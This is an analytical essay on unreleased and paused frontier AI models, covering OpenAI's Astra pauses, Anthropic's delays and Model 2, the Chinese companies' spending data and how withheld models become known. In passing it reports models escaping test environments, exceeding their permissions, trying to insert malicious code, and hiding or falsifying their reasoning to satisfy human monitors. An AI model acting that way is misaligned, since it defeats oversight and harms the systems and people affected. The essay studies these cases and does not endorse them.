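Astra is a difficult case because it is unclear whether a model should count as Critical when its developer merely cannot rule that out. The framework partly supports OpenAI's narrower response. Under the framework, the company should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the framework, should also recommend steps that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The August 7 restrictions fit this description well.

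But the framework also calls for extreme caution with models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed rating, and kept developing Astra wherever the work met its new security rules. It restarted the large run for later versions four days before announcing the rating. On August 18 it still described the framework update as future work.

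By the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, it had also decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. If the halt applies only after a confirmed rating and ends once the company has specified suitable safeguards, it may never have taken effect. A less careful company could read the rule the same way and continue with almost any model by preparing its safeguards first and confirming the rating last. But the purpose of the rule is to get safeguards prepared, and a complete halt might have delayed some of the safety research that OpenAI needed.

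OpenAI said that its framework no longer covered the whole problem and that it wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, not only when a model crossed a threshold. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always intended to act if capabilities were getting ahead of safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's actions partly support this, since it did not say that a capability threshold had required either the two-week pause or the September pause. It read its written rule narrowly, but also stopped much work that the rule did not clearly cover.

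The EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt some policy of this kind, as Fortune noted. But OpenAI itself decides whether a model is Critical, and so when the halt begins.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

In August 2026, four days before OpenAI described its pauses, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed.

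There is some evidence that Anthropic had stopped minor work by September. The company had found three cases in which its models escaped from test environments during outside cybersecurity evaluations. 北京商报 reported that it then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments, and paused non-essential training. This claim needs a second source, particularly because the article gives OpenAI's September announcement the title of its August one.

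The evidence is much stronger for the postponement that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the extra time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Existing Claude models remained available, and other research and development continued (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026).

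Amodei said that no particular incident or security concern had prompted the decision. Anthropic acted on what it expected a more powerful model to require, so the decision is closer to the anticipation discussed earlier than to any of OpenAI's pauses. No one could have evaluated that model because it did not exist. Evaluations of earlier models may have shaped Anthropic's expectation, but the announcement does not show that they did.

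Other explanations are possible. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to work such as alignment. That transfer alone might have made pretraining start late, although it is also evidence that the company was willing to give up some speed. A shortage of chips, for example, can also delay training runs.

Amodei also had reasons to publicise the delay. In September he had called for the whole industry to slow down, and in the new essay he asked for laws that would block the training of models above certain capability levels unless safety also improved. That appeal is more convincing from a company that has itself slowed down. But Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for only 11 days. New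 shareholders might not welcome a delayed model. The delay looks genuine, though six weeks is a fairly small sacrifice.

Anthropic's next decision should be more informative. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic then failed a security test and postponed the run again, that would be good evidence that a test had delayed a model before training. A January start would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might have met its standard or relaxed it.

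Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The wait applies to every new model, even if nothing has gone wrong. It is much longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and leaves more time to notice problems like those OpenAI found in its long-running model.

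These cases involve only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Chinese developers pause more or less often.

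## How many models go unreleased for reasons of cost, quality or strategy?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as the main reason for pausing work in 2026. Companies also leave models unreleased because they cost too much to run, turn out weaker than expected or are worth more in-house than on the market. Such cases are probably more common, but nobody outside the companies can count them. Published figures allow only rough limits on the number, and these depend heavily on what counts as a model.

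### Five projects that stalled

The best-known cases from 2023 to 2025 involve OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The Information reported in October 2023 that OpenAI had dropped a model code-named Arrakis around the middle of that year. OpenAI had wanted it to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, but it was less efficient than the company had hoped. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Arrakis was a test of a design for a much larger model called Orion, and that it trained so slowly that a full-size run looked extremely expensive. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and cost is the main problem in both, but they differ on what Arrakis was for. It was a cancelled product if OpenAI meant to sell it, but if it was a test for Orion, it was an experiment with a disappointing result and OpenAI did not withhold a model from release.

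According to the same Journal article, OpenAI hoped that Orion would become GPT-5, but at least two large training runs fell short of what its researchers wanted. A six-month run could cost around $500 million in computing alone. In February 2025, Sam Altman announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5, and it came out about two weeks later. Anyone who had counted Orion as a failed model at the end of 2024 would have had to correct the count.

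Anthropic said in June 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its Claude 3.5 series, later that year, but it never did. Bloomberg reported in November that Opus had beaten its predecessor in tests, but by less than expected given its size and cost. A month later SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reported instead that training had gone well, and that Anthropic was using Opus to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made more economic sense than selling Opus. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that training Sonnet had involved any larger or more expensive model, but did not say what had happened to Opus.

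Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, in April 2025. It was still in training, but Meta said it had already used the model to help train a smaller Llama 4 model. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results. Staff had also stopped testing it after Meta set up a new AI laboratory.

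Musk promised some subscribers an early version of Grok 3.5 in the spring of 2025, but it did not arrive. In June, he wondered publicly whether to call the model Grok 4 instead, then announced Grok 4, which xAI launched in July. The work on Grok 3.5 therefore probably reached the public in Grok 4.

| Project | Reason given | Who gave the reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Inefficient, or too slow to train | Press | Dropped |
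| Orion | Large runs fell short of expectations | Press | Released as GPT-4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Too little improvement for its cost, or more useful in-house | Press; Amodei denied part of the second account | Never released |
| Behemoth | Poor internal results | Press | Teacher for a smaller model; release postponed, then shelved |
| Grok 3.5 | New name, after delays | Musk | Probably became Grok 4 |

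None of the explanations for these five projects involves a dangerous capability or a failed safety test, so anyone who presumed a safety reason would have had no evidence for it. Safety may still have played a part that went unreported. Much of the reporting dates from a period when journalists were asking whether larger models had stopped getting much better, and people answering that question would naturally talk about disappointing scores. In late 2026, reporters ask more about danger and may hear more about it.

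### Anthropic's Model 2

Some models stay private even though they work well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but its staff used both models heavily. They used Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

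The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. On CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and the older Mythos Preview 54.8%, according to 吕 (2026) in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85%. On a broader index of capabilities, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error.

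Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress. He suspects that this understates Model 2's capabilities, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool the general skills that customers expect. If so, Model 2 was never a finished product in the usual sense. Anthropic's report also covers Model 1, which is roughly as capable as the Mythos models. Anthropic did not expect to use it widely, even in-house.

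Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of these. It did not say how many there were.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a public monitor of AI incidents, soon carried another explanation in an AI-generated summary of the news. According to *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), Anthropic was withholding Model 2 because of increased concerns over misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the same report, and had said that it would not release Model 2, but its statement to Axios does not connect the two. A researcher who built a dataset from such summaries would record Model 2 as withheld for safety reasons,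 which the company never claimed.

Anthropic's own explanation may be incomplete too. Mowshowitz thinks Model 2 could be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. He also points to the low uptake of Claude Fable 5, which suggests demand for an even stronger model might be weak. 吕 cites data from Ramp, which tracks business spending, showing that Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models. Customers were choosing cheaper models for much of their work.

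Anthropic's heavy internal use of Model 2 is evidence against one safety concern, that the model might damage the company's systems. If Anthropic had feared that, it would probably have restricted its own staff's use, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Heavy use is weaker evidence against a fear of misuse, because a company can trust its employees with a hacking tool that it would not sell to strangers.

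### Why keep a good model in-house?

A large model can be worth training even if it would lose money as a product. If it is only slightly better than a smaller model but costs several times more to run, few customers may pay for it. Its developer can instead use it to train a cheaper model, a process called distillation, and sell that one. Releasing the large model would also let competitors train their own models on its answers.

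In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers what companies would do with models that could contribute meaningfully to frontier AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, and the others came mainly from universities, other businesses and non-profit organisations.

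Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company, on government action or on whether weaker versions went on sale. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. That is a broader prediction, since a company could reserve its best systems for itself and still sell weaker ones.

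Participants mostly gave business reasons. Twelve mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned a shortage of computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If customers would pay only $200,000 for the same computing, the company would do better to keep it for research. Six participants mentioned security or the spread of capabilities, but this category combines distrust of how outsiders would use a model with fear that competitors would copy it.

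Ten participants, however, thought financial pressure would push companies to release their models. A startup founder argued that holding a model back is expensive and that AI companies have to show investors growing revenue. Seven participants thought governments might intervene to stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves.

These predictions come from a small group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and got 25 interviews. Those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject, especially since the researchers found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. The study is better evidence of which motives informed people find plausible than of how often companies act on them. Model 2 fits the majority's prediction, but one case can't confirm it.

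Safety may have become a more common reason since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at the two companies. The sources said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

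Mills's anonymous sources did not explain why each model was not released. Some of the unreleased models were useful in-house. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

Keeping such models internal would satisfy employees who fear a release and preserve the company's lead in research. When both motives favor withholding a model, the decision is little evidence of which one mattered. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that withheld a model mainly for safety should therefore also be willing to give up some of its internal benefits, for example by limiting what staff can use it for.

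### What the spending figures can show

Another way to estimate the number of unreleased models is to compare what a company spends on development with what its released models cost to train. The research group Epoch AI did this for OpenAI in 2024. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development ($3 billion for training and $2 billion for research) and another $1.8 billion on running models for users.

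Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced between about spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. Epoch AI put the total for all the final runs at about $500 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of it.

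That leaves around $4.5 billion, or 90% of the development budget, for everything else. This sum would cover nine abandoned runs at $500 million each. Nine is an extreme upper limit for runs of that size, because the money also paid for small experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. OpenAI could have spent the same amount without abandoning any large runs, and could have trained thousands of small models it never planned to sell.

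The figures are also uncertain. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last three months of the year are projections. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. If OpenAI had spread them over three years instead of two, the research figure would rise from $2 billion to $3 billion.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on the documents that both companies published before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

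| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Approximate cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can learn from what others have already tried, but Z.ai's share does not. Much of the difference also depends on a single family of video models. Without it, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, although Denain and Wu regard that figure as a lower bound.

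They also warn that spending is not the same as computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to find errors, than during a carefully planned final run. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computation than of cost.

Capacity for unreleased work has grown since 2024. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That is about seven times the 2024 total, but it includes the cost of serving users, and nobody has published a breakdown.

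Named cases give a lower limit on the number of unreleased models. Public sources describe about a dozen large models or training runs since 2023 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI did not release, at least under the original name. A few of these may be the same model under different descriptions. OpenAI gave safety as the main reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and for abandoning its September 2026 run, and presumably deactivated the model from the Hugging Face attack for the same reason. These three cases are about a quarter of the dozen, but safety probably explains a smaller share of all unreleased models, because the press is more likely to report a safety cancellation at a famous company than a model that was slightly too slow.

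### One model, three or forty-three?

Meta's Llama 4 shows how much the count of unreleased models depends on definitions. Before launching it, Meta tested versions on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sampled these comparisons between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

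A variant is usually a version of a model with somewhat different post-training or settings. A developer typically ends up with several that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks, and then chooses one to launch. A single run can also produce a great many snapshots, or checkpoints. Meta released two named Llama 4 models in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, and previewed Behemoth. If we assume that two of the 43 variants were the released versions of Scout and Maverick, the share of unreleased models can be almost anything:

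| What counts as one model | Released | Unreleased | Share unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generation (Llama 4) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| A named model | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| A privately tested variant | 2 | 41 | 95% |
| A saved checkpoint | 2 | Possibly hundreds or more | Close to 100% |

Even the count of 43 variants is uncertain. Some may have been identical copies under different names, and Meta may have tested others where Singh and colleagues could not see them. The researchers consider their count very conservative.

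The choice of unit matters just as much for the share of models that safety evaluations stop. If each model in the earlier 40-model example had ten variants, counting variants would turn 4 stops in 40 into 4 in 400, or 1%. But counting variants also changes what should count as a stop. A company might reject one variant because an evaluation found that it deceives users, and launch another that does not. A count of named models would include this as an ordinary launch, even though the company chose which variant to release based on the evaluation.

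Choosing among variants also makes the published result less reliable. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, and they scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was chance. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will, on average, publish one that is too high:

expected score of the best variant > expected score of any one variant

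This holds when the variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance. The same problem would affect safety tests. Suppose that ten variants each misbehave in 5% of situations, and a company tests each on 100 situations. There is about a 72% chance that at least one will misbehave no more than twice. The company could launch that variant and truthfully report a failure rate of 2% or less, even though it was no safer than the others. A large number of rejected variants could therefore mean that safety tests strongly influence launches, that their published results make models look safer than they are, or both.

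The most useful unit for judging whether evaluations stop launches is probably the launch candidate, a version that the company seriously intended to release if it passed its tests. GPT-6.1 Astra, Claude 3.5 Opus and Behemoth all qualify, because their developers had planned to release them. Grok 3.5 and Grok 4 are best counted as one project, and most checkpoints and experimental variants do not qualify. Arrakis qualifies only if The Information was right about its purpose.

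According to Anthropic, safety tests did not stop the launch of Model 2, because no launch was planned. However, a company could say the same after any embarrassing cancellation. A company might also decide early on against a launch because it expects the model to do badly in safety tests. Only Anthropic's internal records could rule this out for Model 2.

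## Why do some withheld models become known, and what does silence show?

Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report, and about Behemoth's poor results because people who knew the project talked to journalists. A company that announces its own caution and an engineer who complains about a failed training run will reveal different cases and give different reasons for them. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, and the bias depends on how each one became public. What we can infer from silence depends on how easily such news gets out.

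### How the news gets out

Companies tend to announce decisions that make them look responsible or that they would soon have to explain anyway. OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing the release of Astra, which let it give its own account before rumours could spread. Announcements can also come late, as when OpenAI described its two-week halt to reinforcement learning only after it had ended, when the company could present the problem and the remedy together.

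Big projects are more likely to leak to the press, because many people know about them and readers are waiting for the product. A newspaper is unlikely to report on a small model that failed a test in its second week. Leaks can also come before any announcement. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech Knows New AI Models Ripe For Cyberattacks* relays an Axios report of March 29, 2026, that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials about Mythos. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. In March, journalists still expected Anthropic to deploy it. This is slight evidence that the company had planned an ordinary launch, although "deploy" could also mean a release to a few partners.

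People who quit in protest usually object to something their company is doing, so they have little reason to quit over a launch it cancelled. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns and an Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another researcher, Marks, told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These warnings were more about the whole industry than any particular model.

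Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, but only those relevant to the dispute. A model that nobody used seldom injures anyone who could sue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in his death. They alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before Google. Court records from such cases are more likely to reveal that a company cut safety testing short than that it acted on the results.

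Technical papers favour models with impressive results, because researchers want credit for them. In May 2022 Google published a paper on Imagen, an image generator, and said it would not release the code or a public demonstration because people might misuse them. Papers can also reveal a delay long afterwards. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed that it had first spent eight months on safety research and testing. If it had cancelled GPT-4, it might never have published that figure.

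### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that offers shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if the description misleads them. Securities filings are therefore more likely to disclose decisions that could noticeably affect revenue. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on October 26, about three weeks before the company's initial public offering (IPO).

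Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the weights from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that the company did not name the model, date the delay or say whether the launch was postponed. Anthropic warned that security-related interruptions could postpone revenue and weaken its competitive position. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that safety measures might also slow its models' progress compared with competitors'.

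Five weeks later, Dario Amodei announced the six-week postponement that Ortutay and Johnson covered. It was probably Anthropic's second delay, because the company wrote in October about one that had already happened, while this one moved pretraining from November to January. But Anthropic never dated the delay it described in October, so the two could be the same, and someone counting safety delays from public sources could reasonably count either one or two.

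The risk of theft is probably the easiest safety reason for a delay to explain to shareholders, since the weights are among the company's most valuable property. Anthropic cited protecting its intellectual property as part of its reason. Telling investors that a model had kept lying about its work would be harder, so even a complete and honest prospectus might include more security delays than failed alignment evaluations.

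The prospectus also confirms part of Beijing Business Today's earlier claim that Anthropic had paused some training, which needed a second source. According to Radar Digital, four Anthropic models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests because Anthropic and an external partner had wrongly left the test environment connected to the internet. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and temporarily stopped using the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier. The prospectus does not confirm the newspaper's claim that Anthropic paused non-essential training in general.

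The prospectus is less specific about the release of finished models. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Anthropic tests each model for cyber capabilities before release, and the results may lead it to delay the model, restrict access or withhold it. That statement would be true whether or not Anthropic had quietly withheld any models.

Commentators disagree about how far to trust the prospectus. The website The State of AI argues that discussing extreme risks has done Anthropic little harm and has helped it stand out from competitors, whereas the company is legally liable for what it says about risks in a prospectus. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal business. Both could be right, since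 liability discourages false statements but leaves a company free to choose what it emphasises. If Mowshowitz is right, the prospectus probably understates how often Anthropic has made sacrifices for safety, and the delay it does mention is more believable because Anthropic had little wish to draw attention to it.

### Reasons to disclose and reasons to hide

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most known cases, were both preparing to sell shares in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they had to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and growing fast, while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. News of a cancelled model can reassure governments but worry investors. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes lists the risks a misbehaving model could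 pose to shareholders, including legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments and a loss of customers' trust.

Companies may also have practical reasons to disclose a withheld model. Anthropic had to tell software makers about Mythos Preview so that they could repair the flaws it could find. A company that misses a promised launch date needs to explain why, or customers may assume that the model was not very good.

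Announcing a withheld model, however, reveals to competitors what the company has achieved or which approach failed. It can also create evidence for a future lawsuit. If a company announces that a model was too deceptive to release, and a closely related model later deceives a customer, the customer's lawyers will ask why the company sold the second one.

The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts of why AI companies leave some safety research unpublished. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who still worked there, said OpenAI published most of its research on such risks, but conceded that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. The essay also cites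 a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers.

Much research probably goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time to write it up, as the essay acknowledges. The accounts also concern papers, not cancelled models. But if the same attitude applies to models, a company is most likely to disclose a safety stop once it has a remedy to announce, and least likely when products already on sale have the same fault. OpenAI's account of its summer pauses fits the first prediction, because the company described new safeguards at the same time.

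### Is "too dangerous to release" a marketing line?

Critics suspect that companies withhold models partly for the attention. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, wrote that restricting Mythos Preview put Anthropic in an unusual position for a company valued at around $380 billion and reportedly planning an IPO, but that it could pay off in the long run. Calling a product too powerful to sell implies that it is very good, and customers who can't have it may buy the next one. The Blaze, a conservative news outlet, recalled that OpenAI had once made a similar claim about GPT-2, which later models have far surpassed.

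The GPT-2 comparison is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but Anthropic had detailed test results to support its decision on Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had no such results in 2019. Outside testing also supports the general concern. Axios reported that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by the later Mythos 5. These included attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

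After resigning, Coxon answered a broader version of the charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote, adding that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press and speak more freely in private (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed. These statements are good evidence that people inside the company are sincerely worried, but they don't show why it withheld a particular model, since sincere researchers and a marketing department can want the same announcement.

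Axios, citing The Information, reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to say less about the dangers of AI, which they would have little reason to want if such talk were simply good for business. Another investor found the warnings credible. Anthropic also warned officials about Mythos privately before it announced anything. A company interested only in publicity would have had less reason to do so, although private warnings to officials often reach the press.

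The charge that companies disclose withheld models for publicity fits some cases much better than others. A company that says its model is too good at hacking to release is also advertising the model's ability. OpenAI gained no such advantage from admitting that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. If publicity drives disclosure, the public record is likely to overrepresent models withheld for dangerous capabilities relative to those withheld for bad behaviour.

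The desire for publicity can explain why a company announced a decision without explaining why it made the decision. Anthropic might have restricted Mythos Preview because of the cyber tests, then publicised the restriction because it was good for the brand. A critic who claims the restriction itself was marketing would need evidence that Anthropic would have released the model if restricting it had brought no publicity.

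### The Axios report on models that employees consider unsafe

The largest leak about unreleased models so far is Mills's Axios report of November 24, 2026, on the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources told Axios that the strongest internal models had become hard or impossible to contain in tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors.

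Some insiders thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. As a compromise between general release and keeping future models in-house, companies could sell products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, without giving customers full access to the underlying model. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) compares this with how both companies first deployed their most capable models. Such a product would be hard to classify as released or unreleased, because the public would get some of the model's abilities without full access to it.

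An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned delays in pretraining a recent model. Neither spokesperson announced a decision to keep a particular model in-house permanently.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and they make it hard to doubt that the debate was real. They are a less reliable guide to how many employees share the concern, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. Some also feared that executives would put profits before safety, and may have hoped that publicity would prevent a launch. Most importantly, Mills described only a debate. Either company could still release all of these models, so none of them counts as a safety stop yet.

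### Did evaluations stop nothing before 2026?

Before 2026, the public knew of hardly any model that a frontier company had dropped because of a safety evaluation. OpenAI had held back GPT-2, and Anthropic the first Claude, for more general reasons. Whether the scarcity of known cases means that evaluations had stopped no models depends on how likely the public was to learn of a model dropped in secret.

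Consider an invented example with only two possibilities, that companies hid no safety stops or that they hid three. Before looking at the record, we think these equally likely. Suppose also that each stop has a 30% chance of leaking, whether or not the others do. The chance that all three stay secret is then 0.7³, or 34.3%. If there were no stops, silence is certain. Bayes' rule gives the chance of three hidden stops after we have heard nothing:

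0.5 × 0.343 / (0.5 × 0.343 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.255, or about 26%

Silence has halved the probability to one in four, which is still substantial. If each stop has a 70% chance of leaking, all three stay secret only 2.7% of the time, and the probability falls to about 3%.

| Chance that each stop leaks | Chance that all three stay secret | Chance of three hidden stops, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 42% |
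| 30% | 34.3% | 26% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the leaks are independent, which is doubtful if all three stops happened at one company. The same confidentiality rules would cover all of them, and the same few people might know about them. In the extreme case, either all three leak or none does. If the chance of a leak is 30%, the probability of three hidden stops, given silence, would then be 41% instead of 26%. If the chance of a leak is 70%, the probability would still be 23%.

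Leaks also take time. If a stop has a 10% chance of becoming public in any three-month period, the public will know of 34% of stops after one year and 72% after three. Silence about 2023 is therefore stronger evidence that no stops occurred than silence about late 2025 is.

The even starting odds are only for illustration. Zero hidden stops was probably more likely than three, because companies began to publish safety frameworks only in 2023 and their early models were much less capable. With a 30% leak rate, silence would reduce a 20% starting chance of three hidden stops to 8%, and an 80% starting chance to 58%. Two people who agree about how secretive the industry is could therefore draw different conclusions from its silence.

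### How leaky are AI companies?

There is plenty of evidence that AI companies find it hard to keep secrets. Mills found more than two dozen people willing to talk, and journalists learned about several stalled projects between 2023 and 2025. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the press obtained a draft AI safety bill in October 2026 that Anthropic had shared with only a few congressional offices. But Anthropic had sent that bill to outsiders, whereas a company can cancel a model without telling anyone outside it.

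Confidentiality agreements discourage employees from talking. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it. The episode supports both sides, because the agreements probably kept some people quiet but still became public.

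The decision may also rest with a small group. Sharma notes that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. Many engineers would notice that a training run had stopped, but only a few people might know why.

The public can learn that a company dropped a model without learning that a safety evaluation was the reason. Suppose the public has a 70% chance of learning that the model was dropped and, if it does, a 40% chance of also learning that an evaluation was the reason. The public then has only a 28% chance of learning about a safety stop, even though most cancelled projects leak. Mixed motives make the reason less likely to come out. If a model was expensive and also did badly in a safety test, an engineer could honestly tell a reporter that the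 company dropped it because of the cost.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's move to the stock market, asks whether anyone would notice if the company used its authority to stop building its next model. It contrasts this with the US government's order on June 12, 2026, that Anthropic suspend its two most powerful models. Customers can see when a model they use disappears, but they have no such way to tell that a future model was never built.

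One way to estimate the leak rate is to check how often the press reported a decision before the company disclosed it. Journalists knew of Mythos Preview before its announcement, but Radar Digital presented the pretraining delay in Anthropic's prospectus as new information, even though a delay of more than a month must have affected many employees. A handful of such cases cannot give a reliable rate, and they leave out anything that neither the companies nor the press revealed. The rate has probably also risen, because the incidents of 2026 and the two companies' plans to sell shares gave journalists more reason to ask. More disclosure may therefore explain part of that year's increase in known safety stops.

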